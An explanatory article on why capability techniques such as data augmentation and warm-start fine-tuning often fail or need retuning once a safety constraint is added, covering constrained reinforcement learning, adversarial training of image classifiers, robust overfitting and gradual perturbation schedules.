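# Why capability techniques often break when a safety constraint is added

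## Capability techniques, safety constraints and the habit of adding safety second

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well. A capability technique is any method, used in training or in running the finished model, that developers adopt because it improves performance on the task. A safety constraint is a requirement the model must meet besides doing the task well, such as keeping costs under a limit or refusing harmful requests. A technique that reliably helps when performance is the only goal may do nothing, or do damage, once a constraint is added.

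Four such techniques matter here. Data augmentation enlarges the training set with altered copies of its examples, such as cropped or mirrored photographs. Memorising particular pictures then no longer helps, so the model learns the features that the copies share. A warm start begins training from a model already trained on something else instead of from random values. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual reasons for a warm start: one model serves many tasks, training converges faster, the result generalises better and computing costs less.

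Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Scaling means using a larger model, more data or more computation, in training or at run time. It helps because a larger model can represent more complicated patterns and more computation finds more of them. The same report credits larger training runs with most of the past decade's advances, but gives more weight to later training phases and run-time computation in explaining the gains since January 2025.

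### What a limit does to the best answer

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, is a good place to see the difference a constraint makes. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and R(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Without a constraint, the problem is:

maximise R(π)

Now attach a cost to each action (fuel, collisions, harm) and write C(π) for the total cost that the policy incurs on average. With a cost limit d, the problem becomes:

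maximise R(π) while C(π) ≤ d

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that must reach its destination without exceeding a fuel limit. A common way to solve such problems folds the limit into the objective:

maximise R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight that turns the constraint into a penalty. After each round of training, the algorithm adds to λ an amount proportional to C(π) − d. λ therefore grows while C(π) exceeds the limit d and shrinks, though never below zero, while C(π) is below it.

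In a constructed example with two actions, action A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 30, action B earns 2 at no cost, and the average cost may not exceed 20. Without the limit, the best policy always takes A. With the limit, always taking A is not allowed, and the best fixed choice is B, which earns 2. But a policy that takes A with probability p, and B otherwise, has an average cost of 30p and an average reward of 2 + 8p. The limit allows p to reach two thirds, which gives an average reward of 7.33. The limit therefore lowers the best average reward from 10 to 7.33 and changes the best policy from a fixed choice to a random one.

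Without constraints, a search for the best policy can consider only deterministic policies, which always do the same thing in the same situation. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this is no longer true in general once constraints are added, so the search has to include randomised policies too. In his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári works through a two-choice problem and shows that requiring a deterministic policy can reduce performance by as much as the whole gap between the best policy and the worst. He also grants that it is hard to persuade people to accept randomising, since a website or a self-driving car that chooses actions at random raises awkward questions of accountability.

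In the penalty form, no value of λ singles out the correct policy, which is the mixture with two thirds A. At a given λ, always taking A scores 10 − 10λ and always taking B scores 2 + 20λ. Below about λ = 0.267, always taking A scores higher, but it breaks the limit. Above that value, always taking B scores higher, but it earns 2. At the crossing point both score 7.33, and so does every mixture of the two, so the penalised objective does not favour the correct one. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, likewise construct a problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired policy.

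An algorithm that keeps updating λ can reach the right mixture, but only as an average over training. While the policy takes A, cost is 10 over the limit and λ rises. Once λ passes the crossing point, the policy switches to B, cost falls to 20 under the limit, and λ falls again. These changes balance when the policy spends twice as many rounds on A as on B. Whenever training stops, though, the current policy is either over the limit or earning 2. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in practice. The guarantees for these methods apply to a policy drawn at random from all those produced in training, any one of which may badly violate the constraint, but practitioners deploy the last one.

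Many developers skip the updating and fix the penalty weight by hand. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position* that this is appealing because a fixed penalty leaves a single objective that standard training code can minimise. But the right penalty is hard to find. When they replicated an earlier experiment that required at least half of a network's weights to be zero, they needed seven full training runs to find a penalty that came close to that target. An adaptive method can do it in one. Their more serious objection is that fixed penalties weaken accountability, because lowering the penalty relaxes the safety requirement but passes for routine tuning. They limit this criticism to non-negotiable requirements and accept fixed weights for preferences.

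### Four sorts of constraint

An average cost limit is a lenient requirement. In the example, each use of A costs 30, ten more than the limit, but the policy still complies because B's lower cost brings the average within the limit. Resistance to altered inputs allows no such offsetting because it depends on the worst case. An image classifier is robust on a given picture only if no permitted alteration changes its correct answer.

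A privacy guarantee is a mathematical statement about the training procedure. Its central number, the privacy budget, is the limit on how much one person's data may change the outcome of training, so a smaller budget is stricter. Researchers establish such a guarantee by proof, whereas they usually assess robustness with tests.

Developers use examples to train models to refuse harmful requests, with no formula or proof behind the refusals. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual examples as harmful prompts, each paired with a reply that declines, briefly explains why and, where appropriate, offers a safe alternative. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A low rate on test prompts is weak evidence that the model will refuse harmful prompts that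 weren't tested.

### Adversarial training and AutoAttack

Changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The main defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as one problem nested inside another:

minimise over weights θ the average of [ maximum over small changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

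The picture is x, its correct label is y, and the loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change δ that most increases this network's loss on the picture. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss as small as possible. The bound on δ is the perturbation size, the largest change an attacker may make to each pixel. A common choice is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

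Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the picture by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls it back inside the permitted range. The network then trains on the altered pictures.

A robust classifier is scored on clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy, the share on inputs altered by an attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained reached a robust accuracy of 46%. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones, because the boundary between classes becomes more intricate when it must avoid a zone around every picture.

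Robust accuracy means little if the attack used to measure it is weak. Some networks stop gradient-based attacks by accident because the gradient, which the attacker uses to choose how to change the input, shrinks to zero, although damaging changes still exist. To address this, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and has no settings to tune. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change to the input that changes the network's answer, and the fourth uses no gradients.

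Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. An AutoAttack score is best read as an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack can only lower it.

AutoAttack has since become the common yardstick for robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with the 186 adversarially trained models on a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, but part of that gap comes from differences in design rather than adversarial training. On average, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10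 models at this perturbation size have a clean accuracy 12.01 points below that of the best ordinary model and 7.59 points below that of an ordinary network with the same or a closely related architecture. The smaller figure is the fairer estimate of how much accuracy is lost to the constraint itself.

### Four ways a technique can break

In the example of actions A and B, a new technique might add a third action that earns 12 at a cost of 60. Without the limit, the best reward rises from 10 to 12. With the limit, the best policy is still the old mixture of A and B, which earns 7.33, so the technique gives no benefit under the limit.

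Suppose instead that the new action replaces A, much as a retrained model replaces the old one. The limit then allows the new action only a third of the time, and the best reward falls to 5.33. The developer would have been better off without the technique, although it still looks like an improvement when the constraint is ignored.

A different technique might double A's reward to 20 and also double its cost to 60. A policy that takes this stronger A a third of the time earns 8, which is more than 7.33. So the technique works, but only if the share of A is cut from two thirds. Without that retuning, the average cost is 40, twice the limit, and a system that met its safety constraint no longer does.

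In practice, whether a failure counts as harm or as a need for retuning can depend on how thoroughly people searched for better settings.

### Why safety usually comes second

Most developers build the capable model first and add the safety constraint afterwards. The assumption behind this order is that whatever improves a model also makes it a better starting point for a safe one. They have good reasons to work this way, most obviously cost.

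Developers train language models in two stages. Pretraining, the long first phase on general text, produces a base model, and post-training, a set of shorter later phases, shapes its behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while post-training needs only moderate computation but a great deal of labour. Retrying a safety method that fails in post-training therefore takes comparatively little computation. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) favour building safety into pretraining but concede that this is too expensive to repeat for every model, benefits only the model that went through it and may lower general ability.

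Developers also add safety second because one base model can serve many products with different safety needs. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes two configurations of a single model with identical weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners who defend critical software, and put Fable 5 on general release with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic reports that the two score about the same where Fable 5's safety classifiers do not trigger, and that where they do, Fable 5 scores about as well as an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore reduce capability only in the areas they cover, as a developer who adds safety second would hope.

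Safety is also added late because different companies sometimes carry out different stages of development. A firm may build a customer-service chatbot on a system that another firm pretrained, so any safety work of its own has to come after pretraining. Convenience is another reason for adding safety later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) observes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to implement and has a low safety tax, meaning a small loss of general ability.

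Several papers document the habit of adding safety second. Sam and colleagues write that most production systems "still rely on post-hoc alignment", Shang and colleagues call safety post-training the prevailing approach, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) states that safety alignment happens primarily in post-training. The pattern also appears in image classification, where Ngnawé and colleagues report that nearly all widely used pretrained models in public repositories are non-robust, and that robustness is "often treated as a property to be acquired downstream". Chen and colleagues apply the pretrain-then-fine-tune approach to reinforcement learning with cost limits, although their first phase already takes costs into account.

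Most of these papers propose changing or repairing current practice, which gives the researchers some reason to portray it as late and shallow. That incentive doesn't apply to the international report, which describes much the same order, except that developers also filter some harmful material out of the data before pretraining. There is therefore little doubt about what developers do. It is less certain whether the result lasts, since Shang and colleagues note that later fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken the safety added in post-training.

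## Data augmentation: image classifiers trained against attack

Developers of ordinary image classifiers routinely use data augmentation. The basic recipe mirrors pictures at random, pads them with a border and crops them back to size. Three newer methods change the picture more: Cutout blanks out a patch, CutMix replaces a patch with part of another picture, and MixUp blends two pictures and their labels. All three improve ordinary classifiers. But around 2020, three research groups tried augmentations beyond the basic recipe in adversarial training and found no improvement in robust accuracy.

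### Robust overfitting

A training run consists of epochs, each a pass through the whole training set. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and developers usually cut it sharply partway through the run. In ordinary training, long runs rarely do harm, and a network can keep improving on new pictures even after it has memorised its entire training set.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 adversarial training experiment of Mądry and colleagues at a perturbation size of 8/255, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test pictures peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust loss on the training pictures kept improving. They called this robust overfitting. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal it, because it keeps improving on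 both training and test pictures, as Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) note in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*.

The decline also occurs on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall from 37.3% to 14.5% at a perturbation size of 4/255. Gentler learning-rate schedules smoothed the accuracy curve but lowered its peak. The strictness of the constraint matters too. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is more severe at large perturbation sizes and fairly mild at 2/255.

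Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trace the decline to memorised pictures. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often the network got them wrong during training, then tracked the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. When the learning rate was cut, robust accuracy began to rise on the hardest training pictures and fall on test pictures, but hardly changed on the easiest training pictures. In ordinary training, the same cut reduced test accuracy only slightly.

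The explanation uses a simple two-class model. A picture's influence on the weights depends on 1 − σ(m), where m is the margin by which the picture lies on the correct side of the class boundary and σ turns that margin into a probability. An attack reduces m. If it reduces m by 0.5, a hard picture's margin might fall from 0.5 to zero, which raises its influence from 0.38 to 0.50. An easy picture's margin might fall from 4 to 3.5, which raises its influence only from 0.018 to 0.029. The attack therefore adds about ten times as much influence to the hard picture, which may be an unrepresentative or mislabelled example that the network can fit only by memorising it.

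When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest pictures partway through training, test accuracy rose in both kinds of training, but more in adversarial training. Since it is hard to find the right number of pictures to remove, they propose keeping them all and softening each picture's label in proportion to its difficulty.

### Augmentation against early stopping

If the trouble is memorisation, data augmentation is an obvious remedy to try. Rice and colleagues tested two forms of it, Cutout and MixUp, on CIFAR-10, along with two penalties on large weights (ℓ1 and ℓ2, the second better known as weight decay). They also tried semi-supervised training, which adds 500,000 pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier. They compared these methods with early stopping, which keeps the version of the model that performed best during training. They chose that version by measuring robust accuracy on 1,000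 pictures held back from the training set, so that the test set played no part in the choice.

| Method | Robust accuracy at its best point | Robust accuracy of the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| MixUp | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Semi-supervised data | 59.8% | 52.9% |

These figures come from a small network at 8/255, with each method at its best setting. Cutout and MixUp slowed the decline in robust accuracy but barely raised its peak, which early stopping already captures. Stronger settings did not help because they made the training data hard for the network to fit. Only the semi-supervised data raised the peak substantially. Its final average is low because robust accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch, so it still needed early stopping to pick a good epoch.

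Stopping plain adversarial training early also matched much of the field's apparent progress. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy in its loss function, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%. Rice and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training early and reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack.

Basic augmentation does help in adversarial training. In later tests by Rebuffi and colleagues, a network trained with padding and cropping reached 53.66%, against 42.27% with no augmentation. The comparisons start from a network that already trains on mirrored and cropped pictures, and adding further augmentation failed, though it helps in ordinary training.

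### Weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues reversed the negative result by changing which weights they evaluated. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

Here θ stands for the current weights and τ is a number just below 1. At their setting of 0.999, the copy is roughly an average over the last thousand steps. Training proceeds as before, but the developer uses the averaged copy at the end. With a larger network than the one in the table above, a perturbation size of 8/255 and a mixture of attacks that includes parts of AutoAttack, they obtained these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10:

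| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Padding and cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

Without averaging, CutMix is about a point worse than padding and cropping, but with averaging it is three points better. Rebuffi and colleagues applied early stopping in every case, so the improvement doesn't come only from preventing a decline later in training. Their largest network reached 60.07% with CutMix, compared with 57.17% without it.

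Averaging helps because networks at different moments in training make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one CutMix run. The snapshots had about the same robust accuracy, but on 10,000 test pictures each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. Combining the snapshots can correct some of these errors. Combining the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks raised robust accuracy by 3.82 points, to 56.35%. Averaging the weights of snapshots has much the same effect as averaging their predictions, assuming that adversarially trained networks behave almost linearly.

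Weight averaging works only if the later snapshots are as good as the earlier ones. With padding and cropping alone, robust overfitting degrades the later snapshots, so a long average includes many bad ones. The best τ was then 0.9925, which averages over roughly the last 130 steps. CutMix keeps robust accuracy level after the learning-rate cut, and with it longer averages always helped. Rice and colleagues had measured a slower decline in robust accuracy with augmentation, but this was of little use without weight averaging.

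The best settings also changed. Rebuffi and colleagues found that MixUp worked best at a mixing parameter of 0.2, which leaves most pictures close to an original. Rice and colleagues, who judged the model at the end of training without averaging, had found 1.4 best. CutMix and Cutout, by contrast, worked best with large patches. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending destroys fine local detail that a robust network needs, while patching preserves it within each patch.

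On the smallest network tested, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 50.52% to 52.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.12% to 80.57%. The larger networks in the same family as the main model gained on both measures. On pictures of house numbers, CutMix raised robust accuracy by only half a percentage point, because those pictures often contain several digits and a pasted patch can add another.

### A dispute about when to measure

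Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, rejected the negative finding without using weight averaging. They kept the small network and the training details of Rice and colleagues but replaced the single augmentations with AutoAugment, which combines mirroring, cropping and Cutout with a varied set of transformations that other researchers had tuned for ordinary training. At the end of training, robust accuracy against a 100-step attack was 44.86% with the basic recipe, 49.95% with Cutout added and 55.18% with AutoAugment.

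Tack and colleagues used more varied augmentations than the earlier experiments, and they also measured their models at a different time. They mainly report results from the end of training, when the basic recipe has fully declined, whereas Rice and colleagues compared everything with early stopping. Tack and colleagues' complete method combines AutoAugment with an extra loss term. Against AutoAttack, it beat the basic recipe by 8.1 points at the end of training (48.57% to 40.43%), but by only 1.4 points at each run's best checkpoint (49.05% to 47.63%). With TRADES as the base method, the best checkpoint was slightly worse with the new method than without it.

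Most of the gain therefore comes from reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping also does. Still, a larger network under plain adversarial training kept a lead of 2.8 points at its best checkpoint, so the improvement is real in some settings. Rice and colleagues were right that early stopping is hard to beat, but their conclusion doesn't extend to every augmentation.

The extra loss term had to be changed before it improved robustness. In ordinary training, researchers often train a network to give similar answers to two augmented copies of the same picture. When Tack and colleagues added this standard version to adversarial training with AutoAugment, clean accuracy rose from 85.41% to 88.01%, but robust accuracy fell from 55.18% to 53.11%. They then attacked each copy first and trained the network to give similar answers to the attacked copies. This raised robust accuracy to 56.38%.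 Clean accuracy rose to only 86.45%, so a developer who measured clean accuracy alone would have chosen the standard version, which lowered robust accuracy.

### Variety and difficulty

Later work helps explain why a mixture of augmentations can work when the individual ones don't. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Of the augmentations it tested individually, only changing the contrast improved robust accuracy, and three clearly reduced it. Yet including those three in a random mixture still helped.

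The difficulty of the augmentations has to suit the network. According to *AROID* (2023), harder augmentations reduce robust overfitting, but those too hard for the network to fit lower clean accuracy and even robust accuracy. Adversarial training already makes the images harder to fit, so augmentation can add less difficulty before accuracy falls. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that strong augmentations also make the training images less like those the network will see in use. Its method addresses this by training on simple and complex augmentations together.

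Data augmentation, however varied, cannot replace training on attacked pictures. In *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023) tested an augmentation that mixes the frequency content of different pictures. Without adversarial training, the classifier reached 93.8% clean accuracy and handled random damage such as fog or noise better than an ordinary classifier, but its robust accuracy was 0.6%. Random changes almost never include the particular change that an attacker would choose. When they instead mixed each picture's frequency content with that of its own attacked version during adversarial training, robust accuracy rose by 6.1 points.

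### Why robust learning needs more data

Of the additions Rice and colleagues tried, only new pictures raised the peak, which agrees with earlier theory. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simple problem in which an ordinary classifier needs only one training example but a robust classifier needs many more.

Each picture x in their model is a list of d numbers. Pictures scatter around a centre θ in one class and around −θ in the other. The numbers in θ are about 1 in size, but the random scatter s in each number of x is much larger, on the order of the fourth root of d. The learner computes an estimate w of θ by reversing the signs of the second-class training examples and averaging all n examples. It assigns a new picture to the first class if the sum of products w·x is positive.

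With one example, every number in w is badly off. But the errors point in random directions and largely cancel in the sum, so the classifier is still about 99% accurate. An attacker who may change each number by ε can stop the cancelling by moving every number against the sign of w. Leaving out constants, the two quantities that compete are:

signal from the true class: d

damage from the attack: ε · d · s/√n

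The signal is larger only when n exceeds about ε²s², which is ε²√d. So the number of examples needed grows with the size of the picture, while the ordinary classifier still needs only one. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better in this model, so a better training method would not remove the gap.

The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, every number is either +1 or −1, much like MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But first rounding each number back to +1 or −1 erases small attacks, and one example is again enough. In experiments on MNIST, adding a similar rounding step greatly reduced the data needed. No comparable trick was available for CIFAR-10, where the network's robust accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower on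 test pictures than on training pictures.

However, more data doesn't always bring the robust model closer to the ordinary one. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied the gap between the two models on unaltered test data, again in a simple two-class setting. If the attack is weaker than the difference between the classes, extra data first widens the gap and later closes it. If the attack is stronger, the gap widens with every added example, towards a fixed limit.

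More data can widen the gap between the robust and ordinary models because an attacker can reverse any feature whose link to the class is weaker than the permitted change. The robust model should therefore ignore such a feature, even though the ordinary model should use it. With little data, neither model can estimate the feature's strength reliably, so they treat it somewhat alike. As more data improves the estimates, they treat it more differently. The gap keeps growing for longer when the attack is only slightly too weak to reverse the feature. When the scatter is twice the class signal, the paper's formula guarantees that the gap grows over at least the first 18 examples if the attack is 90% as strong as the signal, and over at least the first 36 if it is 99% as strong.

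These results are evidence against the hope that enough data would let a model become robust without performing worse on unaltered inputs. They concern performance on those inputs, so they do not show that added data makes a model less robust. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes settings in which more data makes the robust model itself generalise worse.

### Generated pictures

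Real pictures are limited, so researchers turned to image generators. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of their work on weight averaging, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training set alone. A diffusion model creates pictures by gradually removing noise. Adding its pictures to adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 63.58%, compared with 60.07% for CutMix. Using both gave 64.20%, so CutMix added little to the generated pictures. Extra real pictures had raised an earlier method's robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%.

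A generator can help even when it was trained only on the original training set. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that Cutout, CutMix and MixUp produce pictures too close to the ones they alter. Generated pictures are more varied and fill in more of the space between training examples. Their benefit also fits the finding that the hardest pictures do damage. A network has to memorise a picture that resembles no other, and a generator can supply similar ones.

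Training on generated pictures has since become standard. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call such pictures arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. Their CIFAR-10 experiments use between 1 million and 50 million generated pictures, compared with 50,000 pictures in the original training set. They also train the classifier's internal representations to resemble those of the diffusion model, which improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

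### Training with provable guarantees

Certified training aims for proof that no permitted change can alter the classifier's answer. One common method calculates limits on the network's outputs that cover every permitted change at once, then trains on the worst case within those limits. The limits often overstate how much the outputs can change, which lowers the network's accuracy. *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* (Frosio and Kautz, 2023) compares its method with certified CIFAR-10 classifiers that misclassify 45% to 54% of unaltered pictures, depending on the training settings.

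Augmentation may well help less in training for guarantees than in adversarial training, or not help at all. It reduces overfitting, and a network under such tight restrictions may be more likely to underfit its training data than to memorise it. But this is only an inference from how augmentation works, and researchers who train for guarantees still use it. Frosio and Kautz train a second network that adjusts each picture in advance to make it harder to attack. When they fine-tune this network and the classifier together, they randomly augment the pictures to prevent overfitting.

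Certified training has also used generated pictures. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses three for every real one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With that much extra data, weight decay no longer improved performance, so the researchers removed it.

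## Warm starting: robust training from an ordinary pretrained image model

Robust classifiers need more training images than ordinary ones, but many practical tasks have only a few thousand. Developers usually address this with a warm start. They take a network pretrained on ImageNet or a similar dataset, replace its final layer, and fine-tune it on the small dataset. Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether this still works when the pretrained network is non-robust and the fine-tuning is adversarial training.

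### Fine-tuning at a fixed perturbation size

They used six pretrained models. ViT and SWIN are transformers, which compare patches of a picture with one another, while ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across it. The other two are versions of ViT and ConvNeXt trained with CLIP, a method that matches web pictures to their captions. The five datasets cover aircraft variants (Aircraft), car models (Cars), bird species (CUB), dog breeds (Dogs) and a wide mix of objects (Caltech). Each run lasted 50 epochs, and the attack's perturbation size stayed the same throughout.

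At 4/255, SWIN reached a clean accuracy of 7.7% on Aircraft, and the CLIP version of ViT reached 4.9% on Cars. Both beat random guessing, which would give about 1% and 0.5%, but they are too inaccurate to be useful even if nobody attacks them. No model did better than 8.4% on Aircraft.

Caltech has more classes, but they look much less alike, and five of the six models scored between 62% and 83% on it. The choice of model also mattered. On Cars, ConvNeXt reached 69.6% and ResNet-50 only 4.2%. Which datasets were harder also depended on the model, since SWIN did better on birds than on dogs and ViT did the reverse.

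Ngnawé and colleagues also compared robust fine-tuning at a range of perturbation sizes with ordinary fine-tuning for SWIN and ViT. Even a perturbation size of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%, and 4/255 lowered it by at least 10% on every dataset.

### Why learning starts late

In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out images rises from the first epoch. With the attack's perturbation size fixed at 4/255, accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech, about epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Larger perturbations brought longer delays, and the correlation between delay length and the final loss of accuracy was above 90%.

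The new final layer starts from random values and has to learn which pretrained features go with which class. But a small attack can greatly change an ordinary network's features, so the attacked pictures give the final layer few consistent features to learn from. Meanwhile, training alters the pretrained features to reduce the worst-case loss, which distorts the ones the new task needs. Much of the training run is over before the network can learn from attacked pictures.

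The loss curves for SWIN on Cars fit this account. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the loss on unaltered pictures but raised it on attacked ones. Under the fixed attack, the two losses stayed nearly equal and hardly fell for the first 20 epochs, as expected if the network's answers barely depended on the picture. In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) had already found that lowering the loss on unaltered pictures and lowering it on attacked ones can pull the weights in opposite directions.

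The correlation doesn't prove that the delay causes the loss, because a hard task could produce both. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether other causes contribute. *LORE*, by Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, independently reports that adversarial fine-tuning is often unstable early on and harms performance on unaltered pictures. This supports the claim about when the problem occurs, though not necessarily the explanation for it.

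### Raising the perturbation size gradually

The repair lets the network learn the task before the attacks begin. For epoch t of 50, the perturbation size is:

0, while t is below 12

target × (t − 12)/25, from epoch 12 to epoch 37

target, from epoch 37 to the end

With a target of 4/255, the attack at epoch 22 is therefore limited to 1.6/255. Ngnawé and colleagues took the two turning points from the hardest case they had studied, SWIN on Aircraft, and used them for every model and dataset. They also kept the learning rates they had tuned for the fixed attack, so the tuning did not favour the new method.

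Clean accuracy rose from 7.7% to 73.8% for SWIN on Aircraft, and from 4.9% to 86.7% for the CLIP version of ViT on Cars. It rose in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. These are the averages over the six models at 4/255:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, fixed attack | Clean accuracy, gradual attack | Robust accuracy, fixed attack | Robust accuracy, gradual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4% | 69.2% | 3.5% | 29.8% |
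| Cars | 25.7% | 82.4% | 14.2% | 45.3% |
| CUB | 47.2% | 77.4% | 23.6% | 34.6% |
| Dogs | 46.0% | 70.8% | 18.8% | 21.5% |
| Caltech | 65.4% | 81.0% | 43.0% | 48.9% |

Robust accuracy fell in nine combinations, which the averages don't show. It fell on Dogs for all four models trained without CLIP, on Caltech for SWIN, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50, and on CUB for SWIN and ConvNeXt. The drops ranged from 0.1 to 5.3 points, and robust accuracy was practically unchanged for ViT on Caltech. In all of these cases, the fixed attack had already produced a working classifier. At 8/255, where the fixed attack had mostly failed, robust accuracy fell in only three combinations, and one of those drops was 0.03 points.

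Most of these scores come from a single attack, an automatic version of projected gradient descent. When Ngnawé and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack on SWIN for Aircraft and Cars, the gradual method's robust accuracy was at most 1.2 points lower than under that attack alone.

Delaying the attack isn't enough by itself. For SWIN on Cars at 4/255, they varied the epoch at which the attack begins and the epoch at which it reaches full size:

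| Attack begins | Full size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 0 | Epoch 0 | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Epoch 5 | Epoch 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% |
| Epoch 25 | Epoch 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

A sudden switch to full size at epoch 12 destroyed what the network had learned, and it never recovered. So the order that developers prefer, capability first and safety second, worked here only when the constraint tightened slowly. Starting the constraint at epoch 25 instead of epoch 5 raised clean accuracy by about three points but lost almost half of the robust accuracy. The standard schedule is not the best for robust accuracy in this case, so a developer who cares mainly about resisting attacks would choose an earlier start.

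Training also has to start with small attacks. When Ngnawé and colleagues drew the perturbation size at random for each epoch, SWIN reached only 30.1% clean accuracy on Aircraft, probably because some large attacks came early.

### Expected robustness

Whether the gradual method is an improvement in the nine combinations where robust accuracy fell depends on the measure. Ngnawé and colleagues propose expected robustness, which is the average accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero to the target. If A(k) is the accuracy under an attack of size k/255, their estimate for a target of 4/255 is:

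[ ½A(0) + A(1) + A(2) + A(3) + ½A(4) ] / 4

For ConvNeXt on Dogs, the gradual attack raised clean accuracy from 68.9% to 78.4% and lowered robust accuracy from 31.6% to 26.3%. Expected robustness rose from 50.6% to 53.2%. The gradual method had higher expected robustness in all 30 combinations, at both 4/255 and 8/255.

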